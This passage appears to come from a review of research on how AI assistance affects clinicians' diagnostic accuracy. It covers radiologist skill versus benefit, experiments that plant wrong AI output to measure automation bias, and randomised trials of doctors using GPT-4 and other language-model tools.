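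With a variance of 4 for skill and 1 for luck, it is 0.2.

Split sampling uses different patients to measure a radiologist's skill and her benefit from AI, so bad luck with one set of patients doesn't make the benefit look larger in the other. Yu and colleagues left out one patient at a time, calculated the radiologist's unassisted error from all the others, and calculated the benefit from the one left out. Chance still adds noise to the measure of skill, which makes the relationship between skill and benefit look weaker than it is, so they also corrected for that noise.

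Using the same patients for both measurements gave a highly significant slope of 0.357. Split sampling reduced the slope to 0.077 (95% interval −0.097 to 0.251), so most of the apparent advantage for weaker radiologists had come from chance.

Yu and colleagues conclude that unassisted skill is a poor predictor of benefit from AI, both overall and for each finding, but their figures for individual findings don't fully support this. To limit false positives across the 15 findings they tested, they adjusted the *p* values with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, and they reported that no finding remained significant. But their supplement gives an adjusted *p* value of 0.038 for judging whether an X-ray is abnormal, which is below their cutoff of 0.05. Lung lesions had a smaller unadjusted *p* value, so under this procedure they should count as significant too. For judging abnormality, a radiologist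 whose unassisted error was 10 points higher gained about 1.8 points more from AI.

Radiologists who were more accurate without AI generally remained more accurate with it. Across all findings, a 10-point gap in unassisted error corresponded to a gap of about 7.5 points with AI. The slope of 0.077 implies a gap of about 9.2 points, so the two calculations give different estimates of how far weaker radiologists caught up.

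### Large AI errors did the most harm

The benefit of AI assistance was more closely related to the accuracy of the AI's prediction than to any characteristic of the radiologist. Yu and colleagues sorted the radiologists' judgements by how far the AI's probability was from the panel's.

| AI's error (points) | Effect of AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | +0.679 | 0.492 to 0.865 |
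| 20 to 40 | −1.509 | −2.267 to −0.750 |
| 40 to 60 | −3.556 | −4.878 to −2.235 |
| 60 to 80 | −6.569 | −8.764 to −4.374 |
| 80 to 100 | −16.845 | −24.288 to −9.403 |

The first row covers 176,130 judgements, about 82% of the total, while the last covers 371. AI therefore helped slightly on most judgements and did larger harm on a minority, so the average effect was close to zero. The pattern didn't hold for pneumonia and consolidation, where less accurate predictions went with better effects.

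The direction of the AI's error also mattered. When the AI's probability was 20 to 40 points too low, the radiologists' error fell by 2.7 points, but when it was too high by the same amount, their error rose by 2.9 points. This may be because the radiologists' own estimates tended to be too high, so an AI prediction that was too low still moved them in the right direction.

Yu and colleagues warn against using these results to explain how radiologists think. They showed radiologists the AI's real predictions, so the size of the AI's error depended on the patient. X-rays that mislead the AI may also be harder for radiologists, and the panel's probability, the radiologist's own opinion and the AI's prediction are all related. The experiment can show that AI raised radiologists' error on these patients, but not whether they trusted the AI too much or were uncertain. To separate these explanations,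 researchers would need to show radiologists different predictions for the same X-ray.

### Why other studies find that novices gain more

Many of the reader studies described earlier found the largest gains among novices, and newer studies still do. *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026) tested a system called OrthoPilot on residents, specialists and experts. On diagnostic tasks, the groups' average accuracy ranged from 52.5% to 60.9% without AI and from 65.0% to 68.0% with it. Every doctor worked without AI first, so practice may have contributed to the gains, but the gap between the groups clearly narrowed.

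Regression to the mean can explain only some of these results. It is a problem when researchers use the unassisted scores to identify the weakest reader and then report that this reader improved most. *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model*, a study of lung cancer, compared two radiologists with 26 and 15 years of experience. Only the more experienced one improved significantly with AI, but she had also scored lower without it. The study attributes this to a ceiling effect, in which a better reader has less room to improve, but luck in the unassisted test could produce the same pattern.

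Luck is a less convincing explanation when the change is very large. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, three radiologists looked for a folded bowel on children's X-rays. One radiologist's specificity was only 55% without AI and rose by 37.6 percentage points with it. Judging from the percentages, about 109 of the children didn't have the condition, so chance in the choice of patients would normally change her specificity by much less. She may instead have become more cautious about calling an X-ray positive. The radiologists evidently didn't just copy the AI's answers, since it found 81.7% of the affected children, while the three of them together found 49.7% without it and 47.6% with it.

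Regression also matters less when researchers group readers by training, as Goh and colleagues did. The range of expertise is a more important difference between the studies. Yu and colleagues studied qualified radiologists, with a median of six years of experience, whereas other studies compared specialists with trainees, general practitioners or emergency physicians. A radiologist with four years of experience may not differ much from one with ten. But this explanation has limits, because even these radiologists' unassisted sensitivity, averaged across findings, ranged from 20.0% to 92.7%.

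How far readers follow the AI probably matters more. As explained earlier, a reader who adopts useful and harmful corrections equally often closes a fixed share of the gap between her accuracy and the AI's. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment moved a little under a fifth of the way towards the AI's predictions. If they all moved that far, each extra point of unassisted error should add roughly 0.2 points of benefit. The estimated increase is lower, at 0.077 points, but its confidence interval includes 0.2.

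The middle half of the radiologists in the X-ray experiment differed by only about 2 points in unassisted error, so the weaker ones among them would gain about 0.4 points more than the stronger ones, a difference that is hard to detect. In the mammography and pancreas studies, readers closed between a third and nearly all of their gap to the AI. If novices and experts both follow the AI that closely, novices who start well behind it will gain much more. The same process could therefore produce a clear advantage for novices in those studies and no detectable advantage in the X-ray experiment.

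The quality of the AI matters because less accurate readers can't catch up by following an AI that is no better than they are. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) tested four junior and four senior pathologists on three tasks. Their gains were larger on the tasks where the AI performed better, and the gap between juniors and seniors narrowed. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of three-dimensional mammography, found no significant improvement with AI for either junior or senior radiologists.

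Small samples make all these comparisons less certain. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* collected results for individual readers from 13 studies. In several, less experienced readers seemed to benefit more, but many of the studies had only one reader at a given level of experience.

A larger study outside radiology also leaves the question open. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy*, Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 32 ear, nose and throat clinicians to identify the likely cause of hoarseness from voice recordings and patient information. One to two weeks later, the clinicians reviewed their answers with the AI's suggestion. Their accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8%, below the AI's 71.4%.

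Less experienced clinicians gained 8.0 percentage points and more experienced ones gained 6.0, a difference that was not significant. The gap looks larger between the least and most experienced groups. Six trainees gained 13.3 points, a net gain of 20 correct answers out of 150, while six chief physicians gained 3.3 points, or 5 answers out of 150. Each clinician assessed only 25 patients, so a single answer changes an individual's score by 4 points, and the study provides little evidence about which individual clinicians benefited.

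The studies are compatible. Novices probably do gain more on average when the AI is much better than they are and they follow its advice. The evidence from Yu and colleagues most strongly challenges the narrower idea that a hospital could use years of experience to decide which of its qualified radiologists should have AI.

### What it would take to test each clinician

Because nothing reliably predicts how a radiologist will respond to the AI, Yu and colleagues suggest measuring each radiologist's response before deciding whether to give her the AI. The test should use realistic conditions and cases like those she will see in practice.

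Agarwal and colleagues report figures that can be used to estimate the size of such a test. For the two main findings in their experiment, the error in a single judgement had a standard deviation of 28 points. Radiologists averaged 167 seconds per case, and the researchers paid the companies that employed most of them between $7.50 and $13 per reading. The table assumes that a radiologist reads half of the cases with AI and the other half without it, and that her errors on the two findings are independent.

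| Margin of error for one radiologist's benefit (95%) | Total readings | Time | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 60 | 3 hours | $450–$780 |
| ±5 points | 241 | 11 hours | $1,800–$3,100 |
| ±2 points | 1,506 | 70 hours | $11,300–$19,600 |
| ±1 point | 6,024 | 279 hours | $45,000–$78,000 |

A test with 60 readings, the number most participants completed, would be almost useless for identifying which radiologists AI helps or harms. After shrinkage, the effects of AI on individual radiologists ranged from −3.2 to 2.0 points for airspace opacity and from −1.1 to 4.1 for cardiomediastinal abnormality. Even a margin of error of 5 points is larger than any of these effects. A hospital would need well over a thousand readings per radiologist to identify even those whom AI helps or harms most.

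A radiologist who read the same cases with and without AI would need fewer readings, because part of the variation between cases would cancel out. If her errors on the two readings had a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), a margin of 2 points would require about 750 readings instead of 1,500. She would still need a washout period between the two sessions, and the test would take about 35 hours.

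It would be even harder to test whether AI helps a radiologist detect rare findings. The panel identified a pneumothorax in only one of the 324 patients, so a test with ordinary cases would include too few to tell. Adding more positive cases would fix this, but might change how she responds to the AI. A hospital might also have to repeat the test after a software update or as its radiologists gained experience. The radiologists Goldsmith-Pinkham followed rejected far fewer of the AI's flags by the second year, so results from the first few months could soon be out of date.

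## Experiments that give doctors wrong AI output

In the chest X-ray experiment, the AI may have made its mistakes on X-rays that were also hard for the radiologists. Other researchers control the mistakes by choosing or writing AI output that is wrong on certain cases (planted errors), then observe how clinicians respond.

### Harm and dependence

Researchers can compare clinicians' accuracy with wrong AI output to their accuracy with no output or with correct output. The comparison with no output measures harm, or how much accuracy falls because the AI misled them. Comparing wrong output with correct output instead shows how much clinicians' answers depend on the AI. This second difference includes both the harm of wrong output and the benefit of correct output, so it can be large even if wrong output does little harm.

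Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) describe a Swedish experiment on ear infections in children in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*. They showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 33 general practitioners, 148 trainees in general practice and 78 medical students, and asked them to decide whether each eardrum was normal, had fluid behind it or showed an acute infection. The participants then saw the same photographs again, with probabilities that supposedly came from an AI. One of the researchers had made up the probabilities, and on three photographs the highest probability was for a wrong diagnosis.

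| Photographs | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 with correct output | 67% | 83% | +16 |
| 3 with wrong output | 41% | 25% | −16 |
| All 21 | 64% | 75% | +11 |

With AI, participants were 58 points less accurate on the three photographs with wrong output than on the others. Only 16 of those points came from the wrong output lowering accuracy on the three photographs. Another 16 came from correct output raising accuracy on the others. The remaining 26 existed before participants saw the AI's answers, because the three photographs were harder.

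Hedman and colleagues reported that participants abandoned 174 of their 322 correct answers (54%) when the AI was wrong, and corrected 784 of their 1,530 wrong answers (51%) when it was right. By these counts, participants couldn't tell good advice from bad, and they improved only because the AI was right more often than they were. However, the counts for the 18 photographs imply an accuracy of 78% with AI, not the published 83%, so participants may have corrected more than 51% of their wrong answers when the AI was right.

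Some answers would have changed without any AI. On the three photographs for which the AI gave a wrong diagnosis, 44 of 455 initially wrong answers became correct on the second look.

Researchers who don't record doctors' answers before showing them the AI output can easily overstate the harm from wrong output. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in which residents assessed breast images, counted automation bias whenever a resident's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion. In the ear study, participants gave 585 wrong answers after seeing wrong output, but 411 of those had already been wrong before participants saw the output.

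### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment with planted errors. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps decide what happens to the patient next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes below come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiology society that published the study.

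| Radiologists | Number | Correct with right suggestion | Correct with wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists shows that their ratings depended heavily on the suggestion, but not how much harm the wrong suggestions did. If these radiologists would have rated 75% of the mammograms correctly without AI, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 55 points and right ones raised it by only 5. If they would have rated 40% correctly, wrong suggestions lowered it by 20 points and right ones raised it by 40. The published percentages are consistent with both possibilities. Each radiologist also saw right and wrong suggestions on different mammograms, so differences in difficulty could account for some of the gap, as they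 did in the ear study.

### Whether experience protects

The very experienced radiologists were more accurate than the others when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and they were less likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category. On Dratsch and colleagues' measure of this tendency, inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0, moderately experienced ones 2.4 and very experienced ones 1.2. But the very experienced radiologists may have found those mammograms easier even without AI, which would explain part of their advantage in accuracy.

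*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids this problem because nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked healthy arteries as possible aneurysms, which are dangerous bulges in a blood vessel. Without AI, all three experience groups rated 60% to 63% of these scans as unremarkable. With AI, the share fell to 23% among inexperienced readers and 47% among moderately experienced ones, but stayed at 63% among the very experienced. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but the groups gave similar ratings without AI, so experience does seem to have protected readers from false alarms in this study.

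In the ear study, Hedman and colleagues conclude that the AI misled less experienced physicians more often. But on the three photographs with wrong output, accuracy fell most among physicians with at least 11 years of experience, from 56% to 36%. It fell from 35% to 17% among students and from 40% to 24% among physicians with up to five years of experience. The most experienced physicians started with more correct answers and abandoned slightly under half of them, compared with slightly over half among the least experienced physicians. With three photographs and 34 people in the most experienced group, that difference could easily be chance. Tschandl and colleagues' faulty AI for skin lesions also misled experts.

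### Predictions with a systematic bias

Real AI systems can be wrong about a whole group of patients for the same reason. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) built this kind of error into their experiment in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and they could choose more than one.

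Clinicians first assessed two patients without AI, then six with it. For three of the six, they saw predictions from a standard model, and for the other three, from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One such model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap explaining which areas of the X-ray the prediction was based on. For the biased models, the heatmap highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in older patients.

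| AI predictions | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | (not applicable) |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

In this experiment, the biased models made clinicians 11.3 points less accurate than they were without AI (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5). This drop was about four times as large as the 2.9-point gain from the standard model. The Hospitalist reports that the loss was mainly in specificity, so the biased models mostly led clinicians to diagnose conditions that the patients didn't have.

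Jabbour and colleagues expected the heatmaps to expose the bias, because a clinician who sees that an AI based a pneumonia diagnosis on bone density has good reason to ignore it. The explanations recovered only 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, and the confidence interval (−2.7 to 7.2) includes zero. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, two thirds of the participants hadn't known that AI could be biased against particular kinds of patients. Many of them may therefore not have known what to look for.

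The baseline covers only two patients per clinician, and those patients always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison. Neither is likely to explain most of the drop in accuracy, since the same clinicians improved when they had the standard model.

### Wrong advice from a language model

Large language models write fluent arguments for their answers, which might make a wrong answer harder to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) tested this on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in how to use and question such models. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the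 six vignettes.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the errors, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Participants' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the errors.

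These averages appear to cover all six vignettes. If the two groups did equally well on the three with correct advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Using the model was optional, and about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably even larger.

The control group received correct AI advice, so the trial can't show whether physicians did worse with faulty advice than with none. All the physicians were trained, so it also can't show whether training reduced the effect of faulty advice. It does show that 20 hours of training doesn't make physicians immune to it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

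### Is it automation bias?

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that Qazi and colleagues found a general effect of wrong information rather than a bias specific to automation. Physicians may also be more likely to misdiagnose a case after reading a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's note or a textbook. Researchers can't distinguish the two effects if all the wrong information in their experiment comes from an AI.

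The objection is correct that the trial cannot show whether the effect is specific to automation. To test this, researchers would need another arm in which physicians receive the same wrong advice, in the same words, but believe that it comes from a colleague. Suppose physicians diagnose about 75% of cases correctly without advice and 60% with wrong advice they attribute to a colleague. If they also diagnose about 60% correctly with wrong advice from an AI, none of the effect is specific to automation. If they diagnose only about 50% correctly, 10 of the 25 percentage points lost are specific to automation.

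The experiment would also need to include correct advice under both labels. Physicians who follow AI advice more than a colleague's when it is wrong may also follow it more when it is right, which could be sensible if they have reason to think AI is more accurate. Jabbour and colleagues included a ninth patient with advice from a hypothetical colleague, but a single case at the end of the survey is not a matched comparison.

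Zwaan and colleagues' objection affects the choice of remedy, but not how much the errors harm patients. Warnings about AI might help if physicians trust AI in particular too much. But if any plausible advice misleads them, they need to get better at checking advice in general, and an AI that is wrong as rarely as a good colleague would do no more damage than the colleague.

### Real errors under time pressure

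Rosbach and colleagues gave 28 pathology experts output from a real AI model, including its mistakes. They trained the model on one collection of breast cancer images, then used it on images from that collection and others. About half of its results were highly accurate, while the others contained substantial errors. These errors are more realistic than ones researchers make up, since AI often does worse on images unlike those in its training data.

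Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate of the percentage of tumour cells as correct if it was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a type of DNA test. Across 560 assisted estimates, experts crossed that threshold to agree with the AI 67 times. They abandoned a correct answer in 38 of those cases and corrected a wrong one in 29. The difference could be due to chance, but the results give no sign that the AI helped experts judge whether a sample met the minimum.

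Their estimates nevertheless became more accurate on average. Without time pressure, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with AI. The two results are compatible because most improvements don't move an estimate across the 25% line. If the true value is 45%, an expert who moves from 60% to 50% gets closer but was already on the right side of the line. If the true value is 26%, an expert who moves from 28% to 24% goes from a correct answer to a wrong one, although her error is still 2 points.

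The experts had a ten-second countdown for half the images. An editorial on the study by Jabbour and colleagues, quoted in AuntMinnieEurope, predicted that time pressure would worsen automation bias. The countdown made the experts rely more on the AI. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the weight on the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on their own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Rosbach and colleagues describe this as anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. It isn't necessarily a mistake, because averaging two equally good and independent estimates is sensible.

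Experts abandoned a correct answer in 19 of 280 estimates each with and without time pressure. Their final estimates in those cases were off by 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but the difference could be chance, because there were only 19 such estimates in each condition and they varied widely. A countdown is also a poor imitation of a long queue of patients.

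### Learning that the AI is wrong

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found that physicians struggled to learn that an AI was wrong, even when they saw outcomes that contradicted it. The AI classified fictitious patients as either highly sensitive or hardly sensitive to a medicine, when in fact all of them were equally sensitive. Physicians gave the medicine to one patient after another and saw what happened, so they had the information they needed to discover the error.

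This experiment used a treatment task, so its result may not apply to diagnosis. A medicine that works only some of the time will fail in some "sensitive" patients and succeed in some "insensitive" ones whether or not the AI is right, so physicians have to compare recovery rates over many patients to judge the AI. A biopsy can show that an AI's diagnosis was wrong in a single case, which should be easier to learn from, as long as the doctor who made the diagnosis sees the result.

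### How artificial the errors are

The supposed AI was wrong on 14% of the photographs in the ear study, 30% of the last 40 mammograms and half the vignettes in one arm of the language model trial. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, a randomised study of 22 physicians, the AI's list of ten possible diagnoses lacked the right one in 8 of 16 vignettes. Few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong half the time, but an error rate of 14% is realistic for some tasks. The colonoscopy software described earlier was wrong in about 15% of the cases in which it gave a diagnosis.

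Researchers use high error rates because they need enough errors to study. If an AI were wrong in 2% of cases, each participant would have to read 600 cases to see 12 errors. The high rate exaggerates the average harm, but it could also make each error less harmful than in practice. Participants who notice several obvious mistakes become suspicious of the AI, while a doctor whose software has been right for weeks may stop checking. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare, and radiologists might overlook rare AI errors for similar reasons.

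The cases that researchers choose also affect the result. A real AI is more likely to fail on ambiguous images, which doctors may well have misread without it. If researchers plant an error on an easy case, it can mislead more doctors who would otherwise have been right, although they may also find the error easier to recognise.

Experiments with invented output also depend on deceiving the participants. Hedman and colleagues didn't tell participants that the AI was fictional or how accurate it was supposed to be. Participants may reasonably have assumed that it was about as good as a real medical product. If so, their wrong answers show how much they trusted the source, but not whether they would trust a system too much if they knew its accuracy. Others may have guessed that the study was about errors and been more careful than usual.

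The absence of real patients could also affect the results. *Do as AI say*, a study of how physicians respond to diagnostic advice, acknowledges that a web-based test captures little of the risk of real decisions.

### The net effect at a realistic error rate

An experiment with a baseline without AI can still help to predict the effect of a system that is wrong less often. If *e* is the share of cases with wrong output, then:

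net effect = (1 − *e*) × gain from correct output − *e* × loss from wrong output

In the ear study, accuracy rose 16 points when the AI was right and fell 16 points when it was wrong. With wrong output on 3 of 21 photographs, the formula gives a net gain of 11.4 points, which matches the observed rise from 64% to 75%. If the AI were wrong in 5% of cases, the net gain would be 0.95 × 16 − 0.05 × 16, or 14.4 points. The net gain is zero when the error rate *e* equals the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, which is 50% in this study.

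For respiratory failure, the gain was 2.9 points and the loss 11.3, both without explanations. The table applies the formula to both studies.

| Share of cases with wrong or biased output | Ear infections (points) | Respiratory failure (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +14.4 | +2.2 |
| 10% | +12.8 | +1.5 |
| 20% | +9.6 | +0.1 |
| 50% | 0 | −4.2 |

Clinicians in the respiratory study would therefore benefit on average unless the bias affected more than about a fifth of their patients. That threshold is very uncertain, ranging from 3% with the smallest gain and largest loss in the published confidence intervals to 42% with the largest gain and smallest loss. The 2.9-point gain already includes some harm from the standard model's ordinary errors.

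The mammography experiment doesn't allow this calculation, because the threshold depends on the radiologists' accuracy without AI, which wasn't measured. For the inexperienced radiologists, the threshold would be about 8% if they were right 75% of the time without AI, and 67% if they were right 40% of the time. The language model trial only allows a comparison with advice that contains no planted errors. Faulty advice lowered the score on a vignette by 28 points, so an error rate of 5% would lower the average score by 1.4 points.

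The formula assumes that doctors respond to an error the same way no matter how rare errors are. It also treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, and it averages over all patients. If a hospital's AI overdiagnoses pneumonia in everyone over 80, and they make up 10% of its patients, the table predicts that overall accuracy would improve by 1.5 points even though accuracy for patients over 80 would fall by 11.3 points.

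## Randomised trials of doctors using language models

To test how doctors perform with a real chatbot, researchers usually assign them at random to work with or without one and compare the two groups' answers. Doctors using the chatbot can get different advice about the same patient because they type different things. Researchers can instead script the advice, as Qazi and colleagues did to introduce deliberate errors.

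### The common design

The best-known of these trials, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), gave 50 US physicians in internal, family and emergency medicine one hour to work through up to six vignettes. Half of the physicians could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus. Both groups could also use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, so the trial measured what the model adds to ordinary searching.

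The vignettes described real patients and gave the history, physical examination and laboratory results. They came from a set of 105 that an earlier study had used to test diagnostic software. The set was unpublished, so GPT-4 should not have seen it in training. Goh and colleagues avoided very rare diseases and cases with an obvious answer. They replaced terms that would give away the diagnosis, so "livedo reticularis" became a purple, red, lacy rash.

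Two physicians graded each answer without knowing which group it came from. The researchers also ran GPT-4 on the same cases without a doctor and mixed its answers in with the others for grading.

No doctor answers the same case twice, so practice and second looks can't explain a difference between the groups. But this also means the researchers can't tell which answers the model changed.

Vignettes also remove part of the doctor's job, because someone has already interviewed and examined the patient and chosen which facts to include. This probably favours the model, because it gets the whole case as text and the doctor has no chance to notice something the text leaves out.

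### What the score measures

Goh and colleagues scored the doctors' reasoning as well as their conclusions. Each doctor filled in a form with three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps, such as tests. Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same six vignettes and form in their 2026 trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. The scoring rules in the two papers together imply the following breakdown.

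| Part of the answer | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 |
| Findings that support each diagnosis | 6 |
| Findings that count against each diagnosis | 6 |
| Most likely diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps | 2 |
| Total | 19 |

The most likely diagnosis is worth only 2 of the 19 points, so a doctor who gets only that wrong scores 89%. A doctor who names the right disease, chooses the right tests and lists all the supporting evidence, but earns no points for contrary evidence because she leaves those boxes empty, scores 68%.

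Scoring answers this way makes sense because a doctor can reach the right diagnosis by luck, and one who has considered the alternatives is better placed to notice a mistake later. But a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more correct diagnoses, and a study may find no difference in scores even if the number of correct diagnoses differs.

### GPT-4 and diagnosis

In Goh and colleagues' randomised trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% (14.5 of 19 points), compared with 74% (14 points) for doctors without it and 92% (17.5 points) for GPT-4 alone. After adjusting for differences between doctors and between cases, the estimated benefit of access to GPT-4 was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The trial was designed to detect a difference of 8 percentage points, so the result is evidence against a large benefit but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

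The odds that a doctor's final diagnosis was at least partly correct were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4 as without it (confidence interval 0.9 to 4.0). If 70% of the control group's final diagnoses had been at least partly correct (an invented figure), the share with GPT-4 would be about 82%, with an interval from 68% to 90%. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a large improvement in doctors' final diagnoses.

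The figure for GPT-4 alone is also imprecise because it comes from only 18 answers, three for each of six cases. The model scored 16 points higher than the control group, with an interval from 2 to 30. The score measures more than diagnostic accuracy, and the doctors had their own conversations with the model rather than revising the answers that scored 92%. The data therefore don't fully support one researcher's statement, in UVA Health's *Does AI Improve Doctors’ Diagnoses?*, that adding a physician "actually reduced diagnostic accuracy".

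### GPT-4 and decisions about care

Management means deciding which tests to order, whether to treat and when to wait, either alongside diagnosis or after it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, give the example of a two-centimetre nodule found by chance in a hospital patient's lung. Even if doctors know the nodule is probably cancer, the best next step depends on the patient. An immediate biopsy may be best for a patient who is unlikely to come back, a scan for one who wants to avoid an invasive procedure, and repeated imaging for one who doesn't have long to live.

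Because such questions have no single right answer, a panel of five people, including two specialists in the relevant field, agreed on a list of acceptable answers for each of the five cases. The lists were meant to be exhaustive, so a score of 40% does not mean a doctor did badly.

The trial had 92 physicians, 46 in each group. Those with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those without it scored 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, close to the score of the physicians who used it, but the interval for that comparison extends about 8 points in either direction, so the result does not rule out a real difference between them.

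Cohen's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that the chatbot alone outperformed doctors who had only conventional resources. In the August 2024 preprint, the chatbot scored 7.3 points higher than these doctors (interval −0.7 to 15.4), a difference that chance could explain.

Goh and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers alone may have raised the scores of physicians with GPT-4. Language models write at length, and the graders gave points for every acceptable answer and took none away for wrong ones. These physicians also spent about two minutes longer on each case, which could have helped by itself.

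GPT-4 may help with diagnosis as well as management. Some questions in the management trial asked for diagnoses, such as what the lung nodule might be. On those, physicians with GPT-4 scored 56.8% and those without it scored 45.8%, an adjusted difference of 12.1 points (3.1 to 21.0). This was a secondary result based on fewer answers, but the difference is larger than the benefit for management questions and conflicts with the near-zero result of the diagnostic trial.

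### A system built for working together

In the diagnostic trial, the physicians had an ordinary chatbot and no instruction in how to write prompts. Everett and colleagues wanted to know whether a better-designed system would close the gap between doctors using GPT-4 and GPT-4 alone. They gave the model a long set of instructions rather than retraining it. The model had to analyse the case independently, point out where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, and criticise each diagnosis. The doctor could then question it before giving a final answer.

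Seventy doctors took part between December 2024 and January 2025. A facilitator showed them how to paste the whole vignette into the AI system. Twenty-seven of them read the AI's first opinion before writing their own answers. The other 43 answered with conventional resources, pasted their answers into the system with the vignette, and revised them after reading the AI's second opinion.

| Who answered | Average score |
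|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors with AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Doctors with AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The abstract gives a score of 90% for the AI alone, apparently rounded from a median of 89.5%. The AI's lead over the assisted doctors was not statistically significant, but with only 30 answers from the AI, the trial could have missed a real difference.

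No separate group worked without AI. The 75% comes from the first answers of the 43 doctors who later received the second opinion. Their improvement of 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) therefore includes any gain from more time and a second look. The 9.9-point advantage of the first-opinion group (4.7 to 15) is better evidence because it compares first answers from randomly assigned groups.

The FDA's worry that readers may not try hard on their first answers applies to both comparisons. But the control group in the 2024 trial, who expected no help from AI, had a median score of 74% on the same vignettes. Lack of effort therefore probably explains little of the difference.

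The second opinion also improved doctors' final diagnoses and next steps, not just how fully they filled in the form. These two parts make up 4 of the 19 points but account for nearly half of the gain (about 0.6 of 1.3 points). Doctors' combined score on them rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Everett and colleagues treat the falls as a safety concern because the AI may sometimes have led doctors to abandon a better answer.

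### A certified tool in rheumatology

Johannes Knitza and colleagues recruited 82 physicians at seven institutions in Germany and Norway for the ALLIANCE trial and published the results as a preprint in August 2026. Half of the physicians used Prof. Valmed, a language-model tool that has been on sale for medical use in the European Union since 2025. The others could use any resource except language models, according to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah. The main outcome was whether the physician's top diagnosis was right. RheumNow's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes the trial in detail.

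The three cases came from published reports of Cogan syndrome, dermatomyositis and familial Mediterranean fever, all uncommon diseases. Only about a quarter of the physicians specialised in rheumatology. Each physician listed up to three diagnoses per patient, with a probability for each, before and after consulting their assigned resources.

Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives the main results.

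| | With Prof. Valmed | With ordinary resources |
|---|---|---|
| Top diagnosis right, before | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Top diagnosis right, after | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

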